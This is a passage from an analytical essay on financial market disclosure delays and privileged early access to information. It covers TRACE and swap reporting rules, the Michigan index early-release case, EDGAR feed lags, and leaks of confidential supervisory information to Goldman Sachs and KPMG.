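US dealers report corporate bond trades to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's reporting system, the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), started in July 2002.

Say the dealer buys the pension fund's bonds at 10:00 on Tuesday 20 October 2026. Under FINRA's *6730. Transaction Reporting*, it must report the trade as soon as practicable, and by 10:15 at the latest. Dealers may not program their systems to hold reports back until the deadline. FINRA (2024) found that dealers reported 82.9% of trades subject to the 15-minute limit within a minute.

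The report gives FINRA the bond's identifying number, the price, the full $25 million, the time, and whether the dealer was buying or selling. If the other side of the trade were another dealer, the report would identify it, but it describes the pension fund only as a customer. FINRA would have to look elsewhere to learn which fund it was.

FINRA publishes the trade as soon as the report arrives, under its rule *6750. Dissemination of Transaction Information*. The public therefore sees the price at almost the same time as the regulator, but not the exact size. For investment-grade bonds, which have good credit ratings, FINRA shows any trade above $5 million as "5MM+", so the pension fund's sale looks the same as a sale of $6 million. For riskier bonds, it shows any trade above $1 million as "1MM+".

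The full size becomes available six months after the end of the calendar quarter, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-17* (2025). For this trade, that is the end of June 2027, more than eight months after the sale. By then the dealer will almost certainly have sold the bonds. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* explains that FINRA used to wait at least 18 months because it worried that traders could use the full sizes to work out a firm's positions or strategy. SEC (2017) describes the plan to shorten the wait to six months.

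FINRA also tried to speed up the reports themselves. In September 2024, the SEC approved its plan to cut the reporting limit from 15 minutes to one minute. Firms raised further concerns, and FINRA dropped the plan before it took effect. In 2025, the SEC let FINRA keep the 15-minute limit (the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 6730* (2025)).

FINRA discloses less about trades in other kinds of debt. Its *TRACE Reporting Timeframes* shows that it publishes trades in the newest US Treasury bonds only at the end of the day, and caps the published sizes at $50 million to $250 million depending on the bond. It doesn't publish individual trades in older Treasuries or in foreign government bonds. For certain mortgage-backed securities, it publishes only weekly and monthly totals of trades of $1 million or more, and only if there were at least five such trades reported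 by at least two firms. With fewer trades, a competitor could work out who had made them.

### A $520 million swap

A swap is a contract to exchange payments. In an interest-rate swap, one side typically pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that moves with the market, both calculated on a "notional" amount that never changes hands. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, has separate rules for what the public sees (Part 43) and what regulators receive (Part 45). Both sets of reports go to a swap data repository, a company that stores them and publishes the public part.

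Suppose that at 10:00 an insurance company and a dealer agree to a seven-year dollar swap with a notional amount of $520 million, as a block trade under the rules of a regulated trading platform. A block trade is large enough to qualify for delayed public reporting. The CFTC's *Post-Initial Appropriate Minimum Block Sizes and Post-Initial Cap Sizes* (2024) lists a threshold of $300 million for dollar swaps of five to ten years.

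The repository must publish the trade at exactly 10:15. The delay depends on where the parties traded, whether a dealer took part and whether the swap must go through a clearing house, which stands between the parties and guarantees payment. The periods below come from *Time delays for public dissemination of swap transaction and pricing data* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. "Dealer" here also covers the large firms that the rules call major swap participants.

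| Type of large swap | Delay before publication |
|---|---|
| Block trade under a regulated platform's rules | 15 minutes |
| Off-platform, clearing required, with a dealer | 15 minutes |
| Off-platform, clearing required, without a dealer | 1 hour |
| Off-platform, clearing not required, with a dealer: interest rates, credit, currencies or shares | 30 minutes |
| Off-platform, clearing not required, with a dealer: other commodities | 2 hours |
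| Off-platform, clearing not required, without a dealer | 24 business hours |

The delays are short because a dealer can hedge a swap's risk, often within minutes, by taking an opposite position in Treasury bonds or futures, so it doesn't need to resell the swap. Commodity swaps have longer delays, presumably because a dealer may struggle to find a good hedge for, say, gas delivered at a remote pipeline junction. Companies that trade without a dealer may also need more time, since few have a trading desk ready to hedge.

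The repository must not publish the parties' names or anything that would help identify them. For some commodity swaps, it must also replace the exact delivery point with a broader area, because a delivery point with one large buyer could reveal who that buyer is.

The public doesn't see the exact size either. eCFR's *Swap transaction and pricing data to be publicly disseminated in real-time* requires amounts between $500 million and $1 billion to be rounded to the nearest $50 million, which would turn $520 million into $500 million. The CFTC then caps the published size. It sets the cap for each category of swap from a year of data, so that swaps above the cap make up roughly a quarter of the total notional amount. If the cap for this category were $400 million, the public would learn only that the swap was at least that large. Unlike FINRA's bond rules, the CFTC's publication rules set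 no later date for releasing the full size.

The repository receives the actual $520 million with the first report. But a dealer has until the end of the next business day to file the fuller report under Part 45, which identifies both parties. The public can therefore see a masked version of a swap before the regulator's complete version is due. A day's wait does little harm to a regulator looking for a build-up of risk over weeks.

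### Europe's longer delays

The EU lets dealers delay publishing large bond trades for far longer. Its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2024/791, sorts the trades that qualify for a delay into five categories by size and how actively the bond is traded.

The price and size of a medium-sized trade in an actively traded bond can be withheld from the public for up to 15 minutes, or until the end of the day if the bond trades less often. For larger trades, the price is published before the size, which can be withheld for one week, or two if the bond is less active. For the largest trades, both can be withheld for four weeks. Technical standards set the size thresholds for each category.

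If the pension fund's sale had taken place in the EU and fallen into the top category, the public might not have seen the price until 17 November. In the United States, the price would have appeared by 10:15 on the day of the trade. But the public would have learned the full size about seven months earlier in the EU than in the United States. For trades in its own government's bonds, a national authority in the EU can allow the size to stay hidden for up to six months.

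In Europe, MiFIR gives a firm until the end of the next working day to send its national regulator a full transaction report, which unlike a TRACE report identifies the client. The public therefore sees the price of a small trade before the regulator receives the full report. But the regulator may have the full details of a very large trade almost four weeks before anyone else outside the trade.

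### What happened when bond prices became public

TRACE gave researchers a good opportunity to measure what publication does, because FINRA introduced it in stages. It began in 2002 with the most actively traded bonds and by 2006 was immediately publishing almost all trades between dealers and their customers. In the meantime, researchers could compare bonds whose prices had become public with bonds whose prices had not:

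effect of publication = change in cost for newly published bonds − change in cost for other bonds

"Cost" here is mainly the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices for a bond. Subtracting the change for the other bonds removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market, such as a fall in interest rates.

Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) compared insurance companies' bond trading costs before and after July 2002. Costs fell by about 50% for bonds with published prices and by about 20% for the others. The difference of 30 percentage points may understate TRACE's effect, because investors could also use the published prices to value similar bonds whose prices were not published. If TRACE caused the whole 20% fall, its effect on the bonds with published prices was the full 50%.

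Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007) examined trades from January 2003 to January 2005 and also found that costs fell once prices became public. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-12* (2019) summarises the result as lower costs for large issues, bonds with better credit, newer bonds and bonds close to repayment. This doesn't show much about the bonds dealers find hardest to sell, for which they most want publication delayed.

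Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) ran the best-designed study. With FINRA's cooperation, they chose a sample of bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, whose prices became public in April 2003, and compared them with similar bonds whose prices stayed private. Trading costs fell for the bonds with public prices, except on very large trades and for bonds that rarely traded. Trading volume didn't rise. Publishing prices seems to have helped ordinary investors without making large trades measurably more expensive.

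Later work on riskier bonds gives dealers more support. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) found the largest changes in the last group of bonds whose trades FINRA made public, most of them below investment grade. The daily variation in their prices fell by 24.7%, which suggests that fewer investors were paying unusually bad prices. But trading activity fell by 41.3%. Dealers may have become less willing to hold these bonds, in which case some investors could no longer sell when they wanted to. Another possible reason for such falls, according to FINRA, is that some trading moved from dealers to electronic platforms.

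A 2018 study by Jacobsen and Venkataraman is more reassuring. It covers bonds that companies sell only to large institutions. FINRA began to publish the prices of these bonds in 2014, and the researchers found no measurable effect on turnover, dealers' willingness to hold the bonds or their help with block trades. Small dealers gained market share.

None of these studies tests complete openness, because FINRA has capped the trade sizes it displays since TRACE began (*Regulatory Notice 12-39*, 2012). The studies measured the effect of publishing prices while the exact sizes of large trades stayed secret. Publishing full sizes immediately might well have harmed dealers more.

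### The proposal for a 48-hour delay

In April 2018, an advisory committee to the SEC voted 15 to 4 in favor of testing a longer delay in publishing bond trades in the United States. FINRA would wait at least 48 hours before publishing anything about investment-grade trades above $10 million or trades in riskier bonds above $5 million. In return, it would publish the exact size of more trades below those limits.

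Three committee members, including Larry Harris, who co-wrote the 2007 study, wrote to oppose the plan. They suggested publishing every price immediately and lowering the size caps to hide large trades better, but releasing the full sizes within days. The table applies each set of rules to the pension fund's $25 million sale.

| | Current rules | Committee's proposal | Harris and colleagues' alternative |
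|---|---|---|---|
| Price published | By 10:15 on 20 October | 22 October at the earliest | By 10:15 on 20 October |
| Size first shown | 5MM+ | 10MM+ | 2.5MM+ |
| Full size published | End of June 2027 | End of March 2027 | 26 October |

The proposal would have hidden a small share of trades but a large share of the value traded. From 2013 to 2017, investment-grade trades above $10 million made up 1.2% of trades and 32.6% of the par value traded. For trades above $5 million in riskier bonds, the figures were 3.2% and 40.8%.

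Supporters of the delay claimed that large trades had become much harder to arrange. SIFMA, an association of securities firms, reported that investors were splitting up these trades or putting them off. One panelist told the committee that his firm could pass on 30% of the risk of a block trade on the day it bought the bonds, and that a two-day delay would raise this to 50%. Eaton Vance, a fund manager and customer of dealers, also supported the delay.

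FINRA's figures only partly support them. Among investment-grade bonds, trades above $10 million rose from 32.1% of all trading in 2013 to 33.8% in 2018. Among riskier bonds, they fell from 20.0% to 17.6%. These figures count only completed trades, and FINRA admits it can't directly measure the opportunities investors lost because no dealer would take a block. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that large trades had become scarce across the market.

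Harris and his colleagues doubted that public disclosure hurt dealers much. Investors who own a bond usually want to keep it, and selling short is expensive. Trading ahead of a dealer also isn't very profitable because bond prices move too little, especially for investment-grade companies. They thought bank regulation after the financial crisis and competition from electronic traders better explained why big dealers were holding fewer bonds.

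In 2019, FINRA responded with a better experiment than the committee's. The committee wanted to apply both the delay and the higher caps to every bond, so nobody could have told whether a change came from the delay, the caps, or something else in the market. FINRA proposed to randomly assign half the bonds to a control group and a sixth each to a delay, higher caps, or both. After 126 trading days, the test and control bonds would swap places. The test seems never to have gone beyond a proposal, and FINRA's current rules include neither the 48-hour delay nor the higher caps.

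Gordon Gemmill's 1996 study of the London Stock Exchange, *Transparency and Liquidity*, comes closest to filling the gap. In 1987 and 1988, the exchange published large share trades immediately. It then let dealers wait 24 hours, and in 1991 it cut the delay to 90 minutes. Gemmill compared large trades under the three rules and found that delaying publication did not improve liquidity, the ease of trading large amounts without moving the price.

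This counts against the dealers' argument, because a delay that protects them should let them offer better prices on large trades. But it isn't decisive, because every share changed rules at the same time, so Gemmill had no control group as Goldstein and colleagues did, and the first period included the 1987 crash. Shares are also easier to resell than most corporate bonds, so a bond dealer who needs two days to find buyers might gain from a delay that wouldn't help a share dealer.

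### Whom the delay favours

The dealer in a trade knows the price and full size immediately, and it may use that knowledge in every other deal it makes before the trade is published. Suppose that during a 48-hour delay, the dealer sells $5 million of the pension fund's bonds to a small insurer at 98.25. If the insurer had known that the dealer had just paid 98, it might have bargained the price down to 98.10 and saved $7,500.

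The dealer may keep that money, or competition may force it to pass some on to the pension fund as a higher price. Either way, the insurer pays for it. Harris and his colleagues objected on essentially these grounds that the delay would transfer wealth from the investors who buy the pieces of a block, who are typically smaller, to the dealer and the large client that sold the block. They also cited evidence that publishing prices through TRACE had saved investors about $1 billion a year.

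The delay exists so that the dealer can sell, so banning the dealer from trading during that time would defeat its purpose. A regulator also cannot easily allow sales that reduce the dealer's risk while forbidding those that exploit a buyer's ignorance, because the sale to the insurer does both.

If publication were delayed, other traders would protect themselves against dealers who might know more than they do. Jane Street, a trading firm, warned that it would have to offer worse prices on bond exchange-traded funds, whose investors include many ordinary savers. The fund manager Vanguard thought a delay would entrench the largest firms and make it harder for new ones to enter the market. Jane Street had more to lose from the change, but Vanguard is one of the largest investors, so its opposition is hard to dismiss as a small firm's complaint.

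Partial publication can also mislead. Harris and his colleagues gave the example of a dealer who buys $20 million of bonds from one seller and right away resells them to four buyers, $5 million each. Under the committee's proposal, FINRA would publish the four sales immediately and the purchase two days later. Until then, other traders would see four buyers and no seller, and might conclude that demand was strong or that the dealer had sold bonds it didn't yet own.

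Hiding the size of a trade does less damage than hiding the price. The insurer needs the price to bargain, while the dealer most fears traders who want to know how many bonds it still has to sell. FINRA's current rules come close to hiding only the size, but they withhold the full size for six to nine months, which seems far longer than any dealer needs to sell $25 million of investment-grade bonds. Harris and his colleagues proposed a wait of four market days, which would still protect a dealer who sold promptly.

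Where a regulator allows the price to stay secret for a time, its own access becomes more important. It can compare what the dealer charged during the delay with what the dealer charged for the same bond afterwards, and see whether customers regularly paid more while the price was secret. Customers can't check this themselves until after they have paid.

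## Early access to market news, sold or given by accident

Dealers get time before publication so that they can offer clients better prices, and the first users of Mythos got it early so that they could fix their software. Traders have sometimes received market news early without any such purpose, because they paid for it or because a computer system happened to send it to them first.

The best-studied case is the University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, which measures how confident American households are about the economy. From 2007 to June 2013, a few customers could pay to receive it two seconds before other investors.

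### Two seconds for sale

The university calculates the index from telephone interviews and publishes it twice a month, first as a preliminary figure and then as a revised one. Share prices can move immediately when the preliminary figure is much better or worse than economists expected.

In 2007, the news company Thomson Reuters became the index's only distributor. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, describe what then happened on the morning of an announcement:

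1. At 9:54:58, Thomson Reuters sent the figure to about a dozen high-speed trading firms, in a format that computers could read. Each firm reportedly paid over $6,000 a month.
2. At 9:55:00, Thomson Reuters released the figure on its news terminals and in a conference call, and other news services began to report it.
3. At 10:00:00, the university posted it on its website.

A person can hardly read a number and place an order in two seconds, so the first step was useful only to firms that traded automatically. Thomson Reuters advertised the service to those firms, but the public learned of it from press reports in June 2013.

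Before 2007, about 150 subscribers, mostly banks and brokers, paid the university thousands of dollars a year to join a conference call where they heard the index first. Everyone else had to wait until journalists got the figure from a subscriber. Thomson Reuters added a faster tier above the existing one.

### How fast prices moved

Hu and colleagues studied trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures around 54 preliminary announcements from January 2009 to June 2013. The value of these contracts, about $61,000 each, follows the share prices of 500 large American companies. In the second beginning at 9:54:58, traders exchanged 2,855 contracts on average, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. In the next second, the number fell to 398.

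In that first second, the price fell by an average of 0.104% when the news was bad and rose by an average of 0.069% when it was good. More than 85% of the average movement came within 200 milliseconds of the first trade. Hu and colleagues found no further significant movement in the direction of the news after 9:55:00. An investor who reacted to the public announcement couldn't profit from it, but at least traded at a price that already reflected the news.

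This doesn't prove that the early release made prices adjust faster, because computers react quickly to any announcement. Hu and colleagues therefore also looked at the Michigan index after July 2013, when Thomson Reuters had stopped the early release, and at an index of service businesses from the Institute for Supply Management, which all investors received at the same time throughout. For each, they measured how far the price kept moving in the direction of the news during the four seconds after the first second. This further movement should be about zero if traders had finished adjusting the price in the first second.

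The table gives this further movement in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for a surprise of typical size.

| | January 2009 to June 2013 | July 2013 to June 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan index | −0.44 | 0.87 | +1.31 |
| Service-business index | 3.07 | 1.19 | −1.88 |

The Michigan index before July 2013 is the only one of the four cases with an early release, and the only one without significant further movement. The estimated effect of ending the early release is the difference between the two changes:

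1.31 − (−1.88) = 3.19 basis points

More than half of that estimate comes from the fall in the comparison index, and that fall is not statistically significant by itself. The comparison may also be unreliable because the end of the Michigan service may have affected the comparison index too. Trading after all these announcements dropped sharply from July 2013, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the end of the service discouraged high-speed trading on news in general.

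The change for the Michigan index alone is still significant. The early release probably made prices adjust faster, but the gain was a few seconds and roughly a hundredth of a percent. Volatility also fell sooner, which helps anyone who has to trade in those seconds.

### What the early traders earned

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, studied the profits from early access. They used records of trades in 118 stocks between January 2008 and August 2009, in which the Nasdaq exchange had labelled 26 firms as high-frequency traders. They assumed that firms trading aggressively in the two early seconds had seen the figure, and that they closed their positions soon after the public release.

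On these assumptions, the 26 firms made a profit of $41,637. Positions opened one second later earned about $30,000 less, which fits the finding that most of the price movement came in the first second.

Wu and colleagues scale this up to about $2.5 million for the more than 7,000 stocks on the Nasdaq and New York exchanges. That estimate deserves little weight, because about 97% of the profit came from 40 large companies, which made up a third of the sample but a much smaller share of all listed companies. Multiplying by the number of stocks assumes that nearly 2,400 of them were large and equally profitable. But the estimate also leaves out futures, where the early traders may have earned more, and subtracts the losses of high-frequency firms that hadn't bought the early figure and guessed wrong.

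The records don't show who subscribed to the service. As a group, traders outside the 26 firms who acted at the same moment earned only $5,000 to $5,500 less. Wu and colleagues point out that Nasdaq's labels miss some high-frequency traders, such as those working inside large brokerage firms, which may explain the small gap. But it also means their study is better evidence that someone profited from the early window than of who did.

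### Who paid for the head start

Wu and colleagues argue that the profits probably came at other traders' expense. They infer this from the profits and don't measure anyone's losses, but the inference is reasonable because over a few seconds one trader's gain from news is usually another's loss.

Suppose an investor has left an open offer to sell one E-mini contract for $61,200. The index is good, and the contract's value rises by 0.069%. If a subscriber's computer accepts the offer before the investor can withdraw it, the subscriber gains about $42 and the investor forgoes the same amount. A fifth of a second later, everyone else can trade at the correct price. Hu and colleagues measured how quickly the price adjusted, and Wu and colleagues estimated what the early traders made before it did. Both can be right, because a fast adjustment shortens the time for such losses but does not determine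 who bears them.

Hu and colleagues tried to estimate the losses by counting how many standing orders disappeared from the E-mini market in the first second. They concluded that early traders could have made at most $21,208 from outdated orders at an average announcement. The true maximum could be higher, because new orders placed within the same second would mask the disappearance of some old ones. The estimate also excludes investors who had just sent an order to trade at whatever price was available. A dozen subscribers would together have paid at least $72,000 a month for two announcements, so they presumably expected to earn more than this estimate implies.

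Investors could have avoided any loss by staying out of the market during the early window. Many did, but they were avoiding the announcement in general. The number of contracts on offer near the current price fell from 11,417 at 9:50:00 to 3,912 just before the early release, and traders withdrew to a similar extent before the service-business index, which had no early release. An investor who believed the announcement came at 9:55:00 might have left an order in place until 9:54:59, one second after the early release.

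The two studies also differ slightly on whether later traders got fully adjusted prices. On days with bad news, the 118 stocks fell by an average of 0.0109% a second in the early window and still fell by 0.0087% a second in the two seconds after the public release. So the claim that prices had finished adjusting by 9:55:00 holds for futures and funds that track the whole market, but less well for individual stocks.

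Neither study shows whether ordinary investors lost more than they would have under a simultaneous release. If everyone had received the figure at 9:55:00, the fastest computers would still have reached the outdated orders first. Hu and colleagues think the early release reduced the fast traders' advantage over the public, because those traders dealt mostly with each other before the public got the figure. To test this, a researcher would need to compare the fast traders' profits before and after July 2013, but Wu and colleagues' profit figures stop in 2009.

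### Feeds that ran ahead of the public

The SEC unintentionally gave some traders a much longer head start. Companies and their executives file documents through its EDGAR system, and the public can read them on a website. A contractor also sent the filings directly to paying subscribers. Fortune (2014) reports that about 40 subscribers paid about $1,500 a month, and that the SEC received none of the money. Most were data services or websites, including Morningstar, whose site is for ordinary investors. Another subscriber supplied hedge funds.

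Subscribers to EDGAR's filing feed could read filings before the public, although the system formally gave no one priority. The SEC's *EDGAR Public Dissemination Service (PDS) System* describes a service that forwarded filings to subscribers at the same time as EDGAR sent them to the SEC. The public had to wait until a filing appeared on the website, which took longer.

Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017), in *Run EDGAR Run*, examined filings in which company insiders, such as directors, report trades in their own company's shares. Subscribers could get most of these filings before the public did. According to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #31*, prices and trading volume started to move about 30 seconds before a filing appeared on the website. That is fifteen times as long as the Michigan window, and long enough for a person to act. Rogers and colleagues conclude that subscribers and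 their clients had an economically significant trading advantage.

The New York Stock Exchange had a similar problem with its own price data. An exchange sends its trades and quotes to a consolidated feed, which combines data from all US exchanges and supplies most ordinary investors. The exchange also sells faster feeds directly to customers. The SEC's Regulation NMS requires exchanges to distribute this data on terms that are fair and not unreasonably discriminatory. The SEC takes this to mean that an exchange can't send data to its own customers before sending it to the consolidated feed.

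In September 2012, the SEC found that the New York Stock Exchange had sent market data to customers of its proprietary feeds before sending it to the public consolidated feeds, over an extended period starting in 2008. The delay ranged from a few milliseconds to, occasionally, several seconds. It came partly from the design of the exchange's systems and partly from a software fault, and the exchange had failed to monitor the relative speed of its feeds. As with EDGAR, a promise of equal access did little to ensure it unless someone checked when each group received the data.

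### The ban on selective disclosure, and a proposal to sell early access

The SEC has a stricter rule for companies' news about themselves. Before it adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) in 2000, companies often gave important news to favoured analysts before telling the public. Regulation FD covers material information, roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that deliberately gives such information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly, normally within a day.

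The rule doesn't stop a company from sharing information with its lawyers or with anyone else who agrees to keep it confidential. It also doesn't cover a university's survey or the SEC's own website, so neither the Michigan release nor the EDGAR delay violated it.

Two law professors, Haeberle and Henderson, in *Making a Market for Corporate Disclosure*, want to repeal the requirement of simultaneous release. Under their proposal, a company that planned to publish news at 2:00 p.m. could sell it seconds, minutes or even hours earlier. It would have to do so openly, offer it to anyone willing to pay, and publish everything it had sold within a few hours or so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

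1. Companies disclose less than would be good for society, partly because they fear helping competitors and attracting lawsuits.
2. Regulators can order them to disclose more, but have to guess what investors would find useful.
3. Traders, journalists and corporate watchdogs would pay to see useful information early.
4. Companies would therefore produce more of it, more often and in better formats.
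5. Since they would soon have to publish whatever they sold, the public would end up better informed too.

The obvious objection is that traders would pay for early access only if they expected to earn the money back from people who hadn't seen the news, including the company's own shareholders. Haeberle and Henderson reply that long-term investors could easily avoid trading during a short, well-advertised window. But the scheme needs some uninformed traders to stay in the market and lose money, because the more investors stayed away, the less the early news would be worth and the less incentive the company would have to produce it.

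Haeberle and Henderson concede that the scheme might discourage outsiders from doing their own research. An analyst who spends months finding out that a company's sales are falling earns less if the company can sell the same fact to a hedge fund the day before the analyst is ready to trade. If enough analysts gave up, share prices could become less accurate even though companies were disclosing more. Haeberle and Henderson don't claim to have shown that the benefits would outweigh this harm.

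The Michigan studies also leave the question open, because they cover two seconds of early access to one economic index, and an hour's early access to a company's profit figures could have very different effects. A longer window would give subscribers time to trade with many more people, and a company that sold early access would have a reason to make the public wait as long as the rules allowed.

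### How the practices ended

In April 2013, New York's attorney general began examining whether the Michigan release violated the state's securities law. Thomson Reuters suspended the early access on 8 July, less than a month after the first press reports, so no court decided whether selling a two-second head start was illegal.

The university then signed a contract with Bloomberg that ruled out paid early looks for at least five years from January 2015, as Beaujon (2014) reports. Journalists could still see the figure early, but only in a secure room, and could not publish until the official release. Any news organisation could take part on the same terms. This gave reporters time to understand the figure without letting their customers trade on it first.

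The EDGAR delay shrank within days of becoming news. *More on “EDGAR Dissemination”* (2014) quotes measurements from the Wall Street Journal. On Tuesday, the day before the newspaper's article appeared, filings reached the website an average of 35 seconds after they reached a direct subscriber. The gap fell to 27 seconds on Wednesday and about 2.5 seconds by Friday. The SEC could evidently have fixed most of the problem earlier if it had looked for it. Even Friday's gap was slightly longer than the head start Thomson Reuters had sold.

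The New York Stock Exchange paid $5 million to settle its case, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first financial penalty against an exchange. But the rule governs when data leaves an exchange, not when it reaches an investor. The consolidated feed takes extra time to combine prices from different exchanges, so customers who paid for a direct feed could still legally see prices first. In June 2014, SEC chair Mary Jo White called for a review of these faster services, according to the Daily Herald's *SEC system born in push for transparency blamed for unfairness*.

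## Bank examiners and audit inspectors who see every competitor

Thomson Reuters sold a two-second lead on a figure that was about to become public. Bank examiners and audit inspectors hold information about every large competitor at once, and most of it never becomes public. An examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) might know that regulators are about to downgrade one bank while a rival is deciding whether to buy it. Banks must give examiners access, and the law in turn forbids examiners to pass on what they learn.

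### Examiners who stay all year

Two federal agencies do much of the examining at the largest US banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. Each assigns a permanent team to a very large bank instead of sending inspectors once a year, and many of these examiners have had desks in the bank's offices.

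The law lets OCC examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In practice, they can ask for loan files, board minutes, risk models and internal audits. They can also read a bank's confidential legal advice, because a federal statute lets the bank share it with them without losing the right to withhold it from others. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic can't see material of that kind.

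Examiners on the permanent team change banks periodically. The OCC replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years, and the Federal Reserve also rotates its lead examiners, so that they don't grow too close to the managers they supervise. The agencies lose some expertise this way, because a newcomer needs time to understand a complicated bank. Rotation also lets one person learn the secrets of more rivals. An examiner who moves every five years will have seen four large banks from the inside after 20 years.

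A law passed in 2004 restricts where senior examiners can work next. Those who had continuing responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last 12 months can't take pay from it for a year after leaving. An examiner who breaks the rule risks an industry ban of up to five years and a fine of up to $250,000. But the law doesn't stop examiners from joining a rival bank immediately.

### Secrets that belong to the regulator

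Confidential supervisory information is information that a bank supervisor learns in examinations and that the law forbids passing on. It includes examination reports, anything derived from them, and documents prepared for a regulator's use. The best-known example is the CAMELS rating, which grades a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), written by an administrative law judge, explains that this information belongs to the agency, even when it is in the bank's own files. Under the rules in force in 2014, a bank could share it with its parent company and with both companies' directors and staff. Its outside lawyers and accountants could read it only on the bank's premises and couldn't keep copies. A banker accused of misusing such information argued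 that the ban didn't cover people who got it some other way, such as by finding it in a coffee shop, but the judge disagreed.

The secrecy protects trade secrets and also helps prevent bank runs. Depositors who learned of a poor CAMELS rating might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Regulators eventually publish the details of large bond trades, but CAMELS ratings normally stay secret permanently, so outsiders can't check whether supervisors treated two similar banks alike.

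### A record of every order

US securities regulators can watch all firms together through a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish their explanation, partly because the records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the database.

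Brokers and exchanges report every order in US shares and listed options, including each change, each transfer to another firm, and the final trade or cancellation. The reports are due by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and the public can't see them. If a broker splits a customer's order among three exchanges, a regulator can follow all the pieces. Each customer has a code, so the regulator can also see when the same person is trading through several brokers.

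The exchanges can see it, though, and they compete with one another and with some of the brokers in the database. They are allowed to use other firms' data only for regulation and surveillance, so brokers have to trust each exchange to keep its regulatory staff apart from its sales staff.

Some investors sued in Texas in 2024, mainly over privacy. They argued that collecting the trades of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything is an unreasonable search under the US Constitution. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use the codes to find suspicious patterns, then ask the broker for a name. This is slower, but it exposes far fewer people if someone breaks into the database.

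Brokers also objected to the cost, which had reached roughly $250 million a year. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for sharing the cost. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers, and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman that year, ordered a review of the whole system.

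### From the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

Until March 2014, Rohit Bansal was an examiner at the New York Fed, where he led the supervision of a mid-sized bank that official documents call Bank A. That July he joined Goldman Sachs and worked for Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director advising Bank A on a possible merger.

Bansal had signed a form that barred him for a year from working for Bank A as an employee or consultant. Goldman's outside lawyers read this as a ban only on dealing with the client directly, so he worked on its affairs behind the scenes from his first day. New York's state bank regulator considered that a breach, according to Courthouse News.

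Bansal got the documents from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed. BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak* puts the total at about 35 documents, passed on about 20 occasions. On 18 August, Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished framework for judging how banks manage risk and called it "highly confidential". Three days later, Goldman gave another bank a presentation that copied or paraphrased some of the framework.

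On 23 September, after dinner with former colleagues, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that regulators would not raise Bank A's management rating. The bank was due to hear the result the next day. Bansal and Jiampietro spoke until 10:50 p.m., and Jiampietro then called the bank's chief financial officer and talked for an hour. Jiampietro denied revealing the rating in that call, but he shared it with colleagues at Goldman the next morning.

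No official order states how much Goldman gained. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist*, which Goldman accepted in August 2016, Goldman's staff used confidential information in presentations to win business. In separate charges against Jiampietro, the Board alleged that the framework appeared in at least five pitches and that Bank A hired Goldman for more work. The judge later treated the use of the information in the August presentation as undisputed. Jiampietro denied asking Bansal to obtain documents, and the judge did not decide how far Jiampietro was to blame.

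Goldman paid $36.3 million to the Fed and $50 million to the state regulator, and gave up some consulting work in New York for three years. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft. *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman* (Kass, 2016) reports that Bansal received two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and Gross probation and community service. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced that Jiampietro had agreed to a permanent ban from banking, more than seven years after Goldman dismissed him.

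The state regulator also faulted Goldman for not teaching staff what counted as confidential supervisory information, according to Orrick (2015). Jiampietro said his colleagues routinely received such information from client banks. That is a poor excuse coming from him, since he had advised the head of a federal bank regulator and had signed a client letter acknowledging the ban, but it is more believable from junior bankers.

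The Fed's order required yearly training, monitoring of employees' email, and the removal of improperly obtained documents from Goldman's systems. The Fed ended the order after five years (Federal Reserve Board, 2021). In November 2016, the Fed extended its one-year employment ban to more of its examiners.

### The inspection lists that reached KPMG

Outside accounting firms audit companies listed on US stock markets, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of those audits. The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it has selected until it notifies the firm. A firm that knew the selection earlier could improve those files and neglect the rest.

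KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had a strong reason to want the list. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits in the 2013 inspections. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had inspected its audits for the PCAOB. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* reports that KPMG paid him $525,000, more than double his PCAOB pay.

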